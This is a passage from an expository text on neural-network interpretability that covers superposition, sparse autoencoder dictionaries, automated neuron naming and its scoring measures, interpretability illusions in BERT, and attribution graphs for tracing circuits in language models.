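where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the entries and ‖d‖₂ is the vector's length. The result is 1 if d is a single neuron and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them, as the invented car direction is. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 0.45. Someone who compares networks by their neurons alone may therefore underrate those with more superposition.

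The study does not show that the directions in a complete dictionary are easy to name. Each direction came from a small set of photographs that already activated one neuron strongly, and participants saw only one of the ten. They also saw only photographs, so the results concern what to name, not whether optimised pictures are a good way to name it.

### What a dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations exactly, and no named feature covers the part it misses. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) report how large that part can be in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*. They trained a convolutional network on microscope images of human nerve cells, some with mutations that cause Parkinson's disease, and then trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on a layer with 512 channels.

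| Directions in the dictionary | λ | Average number active | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 800 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2,048 | 800 | 4.2 | 53% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 7.6 | 40% |
| 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 30% |
| 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 24% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% |

To interpret the features, Park and colleagues used λ = 3,200, the setting with the least overlap between directions. Some of the original channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two structures inside cells, whereas the learned features separated such structures. Optimised pictures of the features also matched recognisable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. But at that setting the dictionary left 72% of the layer's variance unexplained.

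Much of the missing variance may be unimportant, since a simple classifier could still identify the cell type from the features in 88% of cases, compared with 90% from the original layer. However, this tests only one coarse use of the layer. A circuit researcher wants to know everything a later neuron receives, and an unnamed remainder of this size could include inputs that matter.

The penalty can also merge features. Suppose that wheels and windows have perpendicular directions and always occur together, each with strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. A single direction halfway between them, with strength √2, rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of only 1.41λ, so training favours one merged "car" feature. That name describes the photographs well but hides the distinction between wheels and windows, which is needed to trace how later neurons use each part.

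A feature that a small dictionary represents with one direction can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For curves, there may be no correct number of features. Later work on curve detectors concluded that curve orientation is a continuous quantity. If so, ten detectors and forty detectors both sample it, and a gap between two of them is not necessarily a missing feature.

Different training runs may also give different dictionaries, because training starts from random numbers and two runs can reach similar errors with different directions. Colin and colleagues cite the sensitivity of sparse autoencoders to their settings as another reason for using matrix factorisation. Park and colleagues averaged their results over eight random starts, which makes the error figures more reliable but does not show whether the same features appeared in every run. To find out, a researcher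 would have to match each direction in one dictionary with the nearest in another and report how close the pairs are.

An advantage of naming neurons is that everyone who downloads InceptionV1 gets the same neuron 4b:409, so anyone can still check a name given to it in 2020, but a name for feature 95 of a dictionary is useless to a researcher who has trained a different dictionary.

### Weights between directions

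Circuit researchers name neurons so that they can interpret the weights between them, but they can also calculate a weight between two directions. If W is the matrix of weights between two layers, u is a direction in the earlier layer and v is a direction in the later one, the weight from u to v is vᵀWu. In a convolutional network, W differs for each relative position, so the weights from u to v form a grid, as they do for two neurons.

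But superposition also affects these numbers. In the triangle, the later neuron that recovers A has a weight of 1 from A and −0.5 from each of B and C. The two negative weights exist only because three directions share two dimensions, and B and C may have nothing to do with A. Even so, a researcher with perfect names for all three would conclude that B and C inhibit the neuron. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they have come to regard such weights as a central issue for explaining a circuit in general and not just for one input.

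A larger dictionary makes the problem worse because it has more pairs of directions, and any pair could have a small weight that means nothing. Two layers of 512 neurons have 262,144 pairs between them. With sixteen times as many directions in each layer, as in Bozoukov's dictionaries, there are about 67 million. Learned directions reduce the ambiguity behind the 25 possible connections, but a researcher still has to find out which of the new weights matter, for example by removing a feature and measuring what changes.

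### Directions in newer image models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional classifiers. Two studies from 2026 extend the tests with people to vision transformers and other recent models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ask whether people can predict where a feature will be active in a new image and describe what it represents. In the example trials shown for DINOv3, participants see an optimised picture, several photographs that activate the feature, and heat maps of where it is active in them. They then either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph or write a description of it.

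Predicting a location is closer to what circuit analysis requires than choosing between two whole photographs, because the weights in a circuit also depend on position. Recognising the type of scene also helps participants less when they have to predict a location. However, participants see all the evidence together, so their scores do not show how much the optimised picture contributes.

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, used the location test on sparse autoencoder features from a range of vision transformers. People found features from models trained without labels, and from large general-purpose models, consistently harder to predict than features from models trained on labelled photographs. Labels may lead a network to learn categories that people already have words for, or the autoencoders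 may work less well on the other models. Learning directions does not guarantee features that people can recognise, and the models whose features are hardest to predict include the kind that many researchers now use.

The number of names needed is another obstacle. With a dictionary sixteen times as large as each layer, Olah's team would have about 160,000 directions to name instead of about 10,000 neurons.

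## Names written and scored by machines

Nobody can inspect 160,000 directions by hand, or study even 10,000 neurons as carefully as researchers studied the curve detectors. Since 2017, researchers have therefore written programs that name neurons in words and other programs that score the names. Most of the naming programs start from dataset examples rather than optimised pictures, so their names can be ambiguous in the same way as the photographs for neuron 4b:409. But a name in words implies a prediction that a program can check on thousands of inputs.

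### Matching neurons to labelled regions

*Network Dissection*, whose rotation experiment compared neurons with mixtures of neurons, also set out a way to name neurons automatically. Its researchers combined several collections of images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each object, part or material. With whole-image labels for scenes and textures, and colours that a program assigned, this gave over a thousand labels. The method then treats each neuron as an attempt to mark the same regions:

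1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of its image, and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call these pixels M.
4. For each label, compare M with the set L of pixels that carry the label.

The score is the overlap of the two sets divided by their combined area, which researchers call intersection over union:

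IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, counted over all the images.

The neuron takes the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Neuron 372 in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b shows how this sort of matching can go wrong. Its best match was a cat detector, but the circuit researchers judged that it detects whiskers pointing left. Some invented numbers show how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose that the neuron marks 1,000 pixels, 900 of them on cats, and that cats cover 20,000 pixels in total. The score for "cat" is

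900 / (1,000 + 20,000 − 900) = 0.045,

which is just enough for the label. If no label fits whiskers, "cat" can win even though the neuron ignores more than 95% of the area that cats cover.

Adding a label for whiskers would only partly solve the problem, because the researchers merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left" and "top". They acknowledge that a neuron cannot score well if its concept is missing from the labels. The circuit researchers saw similar errors elsewhere in mixed3b, where neurons that looked like curve or boundary detectors weakly matched objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect.

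Freiesleben objects that even the best neurons have overlaps of only around 30%, and that few neurons reach 4% in the network that the paper rates most interpretable. The fixed threshold is part of the reason. If a label covers 10% of all pixels and the neuron marks 0.5%, the score cannot exceed 0.05, even when every marked pixel has the label. A low score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a neuron that responds to part of the named thing from one that responds to something else.

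To check the labels, the researchers also showed raters 15 images with a neuron's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For neurons that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer of an AlexNet and 71% in its last convolutional layer. They accepted 82% and 91% of the phrases written by people for the same layers. This check would probably miss the error with neuron 372, since a rater who sees 15 pictures of cats' cheeks has little reason to reject "cat".

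### Descriptions in free text

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list with free text. Their method, MILAN, learns from people. For each of about 20,000 neurons in seven vision networks, three crowd workers looked at highlighted regions from the most activating images and wrote what the regions had in common. The researchers trained one model to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for a set of images E, and another to estimate p(d), the probability of that description for any neuron. MILAN takes 50 likely descriptions and chooses the one with the highest value of

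log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The second term penalises descriptions that would suit almost any neuron. Suppose people would write "animals" with probability 0.10 for a certain set of images and 0.05 for neurons in general, and "grass near animals" with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.0001 respectively. "Animals" is the more likely description of the images, but it scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −0.68, so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

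MILAN can describe positions, as in "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", so it might be able to produce a phrase like "whiskers pointing left". In four networks left out of its training, its descriptions were closer to people's than *Network Dissection*'s labels were, with average similarities of 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25. It also made some large mistakes, such as describing one neuron as "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", and another as "athletes" when the highlighted regions showed the crowd behind them.

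The similarity scores compare MILAN's descriptions with those of people who saw the same sort of evidence. If a neuron's strongest images all show cats and people wrongly describe it as a cat neuron, MILAN gets a high score for giving the same wrong description.

### An agent that runs experiments

An experiment can separate things that usually occur together in photographs. MAIA, an agent that Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs such experiments with a language model that also accepts images and writes short programs. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), which reuses MAIA, these programs can fetch the photographs that activate a neuron most, generate images from a text prompt, edit an image as instructed, and run any image through the network to see how strongly and where the neuron responds. The agent tests a hypothesis with a few prompts or edits, revises it, and then writes a description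 and a short label. In *AnyBottle*, it has to conclude after 25 rounds.

To test neuron 372, an agent could erase the whiskers from a photograph of a cat, or mirror the photograph so that the whiskers point the other way. If the activation fell in both cases, "cat" would be the wrong name. This resembles the experiments in which researchers drew curves and varied one property at a time, although an image editor may change more than it was instructed to.

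The experiments make the method slow and expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports costs of about $65 to describe 100 neurons of a residual network and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer. These figures include second attempts for roughly 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, that had received no description at first. At those rates, describing Olah's 10,000 neurons would cost about $6,500 to $11,600. Several open models tested in place of GPT-4o either could not write working code or lost track of the images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives a similar agent more freedom, including access to variables from its earlier experiments.

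### One language model explains another

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied automatic naming to text and combined it with an automatic score. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation at every token. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads some texts with the neuron's activation beside each token and writes a short explanation.
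2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and a text, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's summary reports that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

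Later versions cost much less. EleutherAI estimates that its pipeline could name 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 for $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model that writes the explanations, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. That is less than a cent per feature, so MAIA's experiments cost at least a hundred times as much per neuron.

Researchers have since taken the method back to images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used the language model Gemma both to explain the features of a vision model and to predict their activations. The example prompt gives Gemma captions of image patches, such as a description of a lush green field, alongside the activations. The explanation therefore cannot include details that the captions omit, such as the direction of a cat's whiskers. Because Gemma performs both steps, the score may also depend on interpretations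 that another reader would not share.

### Two ways for a name to be wrong

The named thing can be present without activating the neuron, and the neuron can activate without the named thing. Researchers measure these failures separately:

precision = inputs with the named thing that activate the neuron / all inputs with the named thing

recall = inputs with the named thing that activate the neuron / all inputs that activate the neuron.

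Some papers swap the terms "precision" and "recall", so a reader has to check the definitions. A common way to combine the two measures is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Suppose that a whisker neuron like 372 activates on 100 of 10,000 photographs. With invented counts, four possible names score as follows:

| Name | Photographs containing it | Of these, number that activate the neuron | Precision | Recall | F1 |
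|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 4,000 | 98 | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Cat | 400 | 90 | 23% | 90% | 36% |
| Whiskers pointing left | 110 | 94 | 85% | 94% | 90% |
| Kitten's whiskers pointing left | 20 | 19 | 95% | 19% | 32% |

Looking only at the most activating photographs measures recall, and "animal" scores highest on that. The name about kittens scores highest on precision, which is measured by generating images from a name and checking whether they activate the neuron. Simple accuracy, the share of photographs on which the name and the neuron agree, is even less useful. "Unicorn" would be right on 99% of the photographs, because the neuron is inactive on 99% and none contains a unicorn, while "cat" would be right on only about 97%.

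Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both kinds of error for 300 of the explanations by Bills and colleagues, chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8. To estimate precision, they had another language model list words and phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. To estimate recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether these tokens fit the explanation.

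Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. For instance, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Among the 300 explanations, the original score barely correlated with F1 (−0.1). But all 300 had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow can hide a correlation that exists over the full range.

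Huang and colleagues trace the high original scores to the choice of test texts. Each score came from ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. The score would almost never reveal the error, even though the explanation is wrong about one of the two years it names.

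Their own test is strict in another way, because it counts any activation above zero. The curve detector 3b:379 is often weakly active on images without a clear curve, so "curve" would also have low recall on this test, even though curves account for most of the neuron's output. The 0.50 fairly measures how often an explanation fits when a neuron is active at all, but it may understate how well the explanation fits strong activations.

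### Testing the measures

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used two sanity checks to compare 18 measures of how well a name fits a neuron. In the first, they randomly deleted half of the positive labels for a neuron's correct concept, to imitate a name that is too specific. In the second, they randomly added positive labels until there were twice as many, to imitate a name that is too general. To pass, a measure had to give a lower score in both cases for more than 90% of neurons, both real and idealised.

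Five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over many thresholds. F1 and intersection over union always rank names in the same order. Recall failed completely on the added labels because it counts only inputs that activate the neuron, and the extra labels fall on other inputs. Many of the other failures involved rarely active neurons, whose scores depend mostly on the inputs that don't activate them. This matters for sparse autoencoder features, most of which are rarely active.

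A good measure can also fail on a badly chosen sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlation over all inputs, adding labels lowered the score for 99.9% of real neurons. That figure fell to 60% when they used half strongly activating inputs and half random ones, as Bills and colleagues had, so overly general names can keep high scores on such a sample. Bills and colleagues had noticed that their explanations were too broad, and they credit Leo Gao with seeing this first.

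The whisker neuron shows how large the effect can be. When names are scored on the 100 photographs that activate it and a random 100 that do not, the F1 score for "cat" rises from 36% to 93%, because 90 of the activating photographs contain cats but only about three of the others do. The correct name scores 97%, so the gap between the two names shrinks from 54 points to four. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) scores its names by F1 on held-out activating samples and random negatives, so its scores may have the same weakness. The paper describes F1 only as a lightweight proxy for confidence in a description.

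One remedy is to include near misses among the test inputs, such as cats whose whiskers point right. Researchers can generate these images, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually count images generated from a name as positive and all others as negative, even though some of the others also contain the named thing. Because so many labels are missing, researchers tend to use measures that don't penalise overly specific names, including the one in MAIA's original evaluation. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did for text.

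They also tested the measures on neurons whose correct names they knew, such as output neurons. Correlation over all inputs was best at scoring right names above wrong ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the mixture of top and random inputs. Passing the sanity checks is only a minimum requirement, and using a measure that passes still requires deciding which of thousands of inputs contain the named thing.

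### Select, hypothesise, verify

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, built a check into the naming process itself. They studied neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers, in three stages:

1. **Select.** Keep a neuron only if its activation at the 99th percentile is at least about ten times its median, which suggests a clear preference. Take its 20 most activating photographs.
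2. **Hypothesise.** Crop each photograph to the most active region and group similar crops. For each group, use CLIP, the network that matches images with text, to choose the two best-fitting phrases from a list.
3. **Verify.** Generate images from each phrase and calculate the activation rate, the share of them that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photographs do.

For neuron 162 of a residual network, the photographs suggested two names, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Images of curly coats had an activation rate of 0.98 and images of beards 0.26, so the method rejected the second name. Because the method groups the crops first, it can also give a polysemantic neuron more than one name.

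In a larger residual network, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also uses CLIP to choose names from a list. But Ji and colleagues discard every hypothesis below the initial average and then average the rest. If four hypotheses had rates of 0.98, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.26, this would raise the average from 0.64 to 0.94 without making any name more accurate. The version without verification averaged 72.87%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect. Some of the remaining advantage of about 15 points may come from leaving out neurons without a clear preference.

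The advantage nearly disappears on output neurons, where the correct names are known. The average similarity between the chosen names and the true class names was 0.791 for the new method and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. The activation rate is also a form of precision, so the name about kittens in the table would pass easily. Verification is a good way to reject a false name such as "small round beards", but it doesn't show that a name that passes covers everything that activates the neuron.

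The check also depends on the image generator. The average activation rate was 75% for a classifier of satellite photographs, which the generator reproduces poorly, and 84% for a classifier of ordinary places. A low rate may therefore come from poor images of the concept rather than a wrong name.

### From a score to a role

All these scores measure whether a name agrees with a neuron's activations on a sample of inputs. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the names predict how neurons affect the model's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They made such replacements in tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and chose the groups of neurons by their GPT-4 explanations.

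In most tasks, these groups changed the answers no more than random groups of the same size did. Neurons with explanations about numbers did better than random, but much worse than neurons the researchers chose directly by how well their activations matched the relevant tokens. Useful neurons therefore existed, but the explanations were a poor guide to them. Even the better groups often contained hundreds of neurons, however, and the researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer as predicted.

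Names have been more useful in some image classifiers. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. They then tested it on photographs with random names in the corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons. Removing 13 of these 300 raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points from 58.8%, while a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions gained less than one point. The researchers used the misleading photographs to decide when to stop removing neurons, but the gain was still 3.1 points when they did not. Ji and colleagues report that removing a neuron that responds to cats' eyes mainly reduced accuracy on cats and their relatives.

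In both cases, as with the right-facing heads in InceptionV1, the evidence about the neuron's role came from removing it, not from its name's score. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The explanation "full stops" could score perfectly in either case, so a researcher would have to trace or change the neuron's effects on later layers to find out which role it has.

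## Names in the circuits of language models

Researchers tracing circuits in language models also need names for the parts, but they can seldom use an optimised input as the name. Feature visualisation changes an image in small steps, each of which produces another image. Text can't be changed this gradually because each token comes from a fixed list, with no intermediate steps between "cat" and "car".

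### Gradient ascent on words

BERT, a language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The input for one token is a row of 30,522 numbers, with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other. BERT multiplies this row by a table to get an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that represents the token inside the network. Gradient ascent can start from such a row, but after one step the row might contain 0.9 for "cat", 0.2 for "river" and −0.1 for "seven". BERT can process this mixture, but it isn't readable text. Rounding to the nearest token after every step does not help, because after a small step the nearest token is usually still the one it started from. If the text is one token long, a program can try the whole vocabulary, but ten tokens can form about 7 × 10^44 sequences.

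Two earlier groups, in 2018 and 2020, forced the search to end on real tokens. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, followed the gradient without that constraint and then measured how close the result was to a word. They sampled 924 of the numbers that BERT's twelve layers output and treated each as a neuron. For each neuron, they optimised a single token for 5,000 steps without a regulariser.

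The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real token for each neuron reached 1.3, or 3% of that. On average, an optimised input had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the nearest word. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". The nearest words for one neuron in the last layer were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

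Baeumel and colleagues take this as strong evidence that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. The evidence is weaker than that, because the same method without regularisers also produces noise for image neurons that respond to something recognisable. They say that the inputs may be adversarial and that regularisers might help. A search over one token also can't find a phrase or a grammatical pattern.

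The researchers then chose 100 words and, for each, found the neurons that it activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum activation. When they optimised an input to activate 10 of these neurons together, the nearest word was never the original. With 250 neurons, it was the original for 67% of the words, and with 450 neurons, for 65%. Gradient ascent can therefore recover a word from a large group of neurons. But the researchers had used the word to choose the group, so someone starting with an unknown group of neurons could not count on this method to name it.

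### One neuron, several clear meanings

Most names for neurons in language models therefore come from dataset examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how badly these examples can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a marker at the start of the text. Researchers often use these numbers as a summary of the whole sentence.

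Neuron 221 was harder to name than it first seemed, because the sentences that activated it most differed between datasets. The Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date, and those in the novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

To find out how common this is, the researchers looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they shared. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 numbers), and others contained sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top examples or random.

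| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked meaningful about as often as neurons did. The patterns also changed from one collection to another, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

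The geometry of BERT's sentence vectors explains much of why a neuron's top sentences can share one topic in one collection of text and a different topic in another. Suppose a neuron outputs only the first coordinate of a point. Its highest output in one collection might come from (3, 5), in a region full of questions about songs, and its highest in another from (3, −5), in a region full of dates. The neuron outputs 3 for both. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the next-highest sentences in each collection often come from the same region as the highest and share its topic, whatever the neuron represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues confirmed that the collections lie in largely separate regions, and that sets of top sentences with a visible pattern came from tighter clusters than sets without one.

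Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons, but the illusion remained when the researchers removed such outliers. The readers may also have read some of the patterns into the sentences, since the most generous reader found nearly three times as many per set as the strictest.

Some of what a neuron represents holds generally, but most of what a researcher sees in one collection does not. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four collections, where chance would produce almost none.

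A name based on top examples is a claim about one dataset until someone repeats the search on a different kind of text. The result for random directions is a reason to compare the neuron with them too, since a shared pattern is weak evidence for a neuron's name if random directions show patterns just as often. Both BERT studies may overstate the problem, because they used the output of a layer, where BERT does not apply a nonlinearity to each number separately. Olah's reason for expecting features to line up with neurons therefore does not apply there.

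### How to build an attribution graph

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, name learned features instead of neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw these features and their effects on one another as an attribution graph, which traces how a model produced one token in response to one prompt.

The models they study keep a vector for every token, and each layer adds something to it. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. Between the attention steps, blocks of neurons process each vector separately. The method has seven steps:

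1. **Replace the neurons.** The researchers train an auxiliary network, a cross-layer transcoder, to predict what the blocks of neurons will output from what goes into them. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but learns to do the neurons' work with a few active features. Each feature reads a token's vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. **Fix a prompt.** They run the original model on the prompt, keep its attention at the recorded values, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The result then matches the model's output exactly.
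3. **Calculate the effects.** With attention fixed, the direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is aₛ · wₛₜ, the activation of s times a weight.
4. **Prune.** A program keeps the features and connections with the most influence on the output.
5. **Label.** A person names each feature from texts that activate it, tokens that it makes more or less likely, and its connections.
6. **Group.** The person merges features that play the same part in this prompt into a "supernode".
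7. **Intervene.** The researchers change the features' activations in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Suppose a feature receives input from two earlier features, one with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and the other with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2. An error term adds 0.4. The total input is 2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8. The graph accounts for all of it, but nobody can name the source of the 0.4.

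The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Without the error terms, the 18-layer model still chose the same next token for half of the test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text.

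The error terms guarantee that a graph matches the model's output on the chosen prompt, so this match is no evidence for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they made the same change in the original model and in the graph's version of it, the results were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, and the graph's version became especially poor at predicting the size of effects.

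### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Once its features are labelled and grouped, the graph shows two main kinds of calculation in parallel. One combines approximate values, such as a number near 30 and a number near 59, to estimate the sum at about 92. The other handles only the last digits. A feature labelled "_6 + _9" is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it excites features for sums that end in 5. The estimate and the last digit together support 95.

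Arithmetic allows an unusually strict test of these names. The researchers ran all 10,000 problems with pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on every problem. Each plot shows everything that activates the feature within this set, so nobody has to guess from a few examples.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect features like "_6 + _9". Before the nonlinearity, a feature's total is a constant plus one contribution from each number, so the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, though neither of those pairs makes 5. A feature computed in a single step from the two numbers therefore cannot respond to every pair that makes 5 and to nothing else. The network needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

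The researchers then reversed the sign of the features for a last digit of 6, and the model answered 98. The labels suggest that the model still estimated a number in the nineties but now used the last digit of 9 + 9. But when the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a last digit of 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. They warn against reading much into the first result.

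Without labels, these experiments show only that turning down one group of features weakens certain other groups and changes the answer from 95 to 98. The conclusion that the model works out the last digit separately from the approximate size depends on the labels, which the plots support in this case. Most features of a language model can't be plotted this way. Even for addition, the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled the features from ordinary dataset examples.

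Grouping features into supernodes adds another layer of interpretation. Given the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merge them because only the initial D matters here. That is sensible for this prompt, but another could call for a different grouping. In another graph, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The interventions usually change a whole supernode at once, at whichever range of layers gives the largest effect. They can confirm what the group does together, but they hardly test each feature's name, and choosing the range this way makes a confirming result more likely.

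### What the graphs leave out

The graphs take the model's attention as given, so they do not show why the model moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but does not show how the model recognised that 1945 was correct. Even if every label in the graph were accurate, the explanation would still lack this key step.

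Anthropic has since addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025), which explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. The research group OpenMOSS has also replaced attention with sparse, readable components, which people can inspect for the model Qwen3-1.7B.

Error terms can hide as much of a model's computation as attention does. In one prompt, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be what matters. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress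 them. To explain a confident wrong answer, a researcher has to ask why the features for being unable to answer were inactive, but the graph does not show those features by default.

Features can also have the wrong level of detail. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split the job of predicting "during" among narrower features. As with sparse autoencoders, larger dictionaries tend to produce narrower features, so people have more grouping to do.

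### An open library for circuit tracing

Anthropic's models are not open to outside researchers. *Circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a free software library that makes the method available for public models. It builds and prunes the graph for a prompt, displays it for labelling and grouping, and runs interventions. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger ones. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing and labelling features, also lets people trace some models without writing code.

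The library does not train transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues say that training them takes significant resources up front. Users can instead download existing transcoders for several models, including a set with 2.5 million features for Gemma-2.

Hanna and colleagues used that set to study how Gemma-2 names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They labelled the graph by hand and found features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. They found features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

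This is good evidence for an intermediate step, since merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to make it name the capital of California. But the label could still be wrong in its details, because the model might also answer Sacramento if the features represented Oakland or the area around it. A researcher could check this by testing whether prompts about other Californian cities activate the same features. It is also unclear whether the features have as much influence at their normal strength, since the experiment used large multipliers.

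The library makes circuits easier to compute but not easier to name. Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual processes", and say nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs for many prompts into one account of a task.

### Names from weights and interactions

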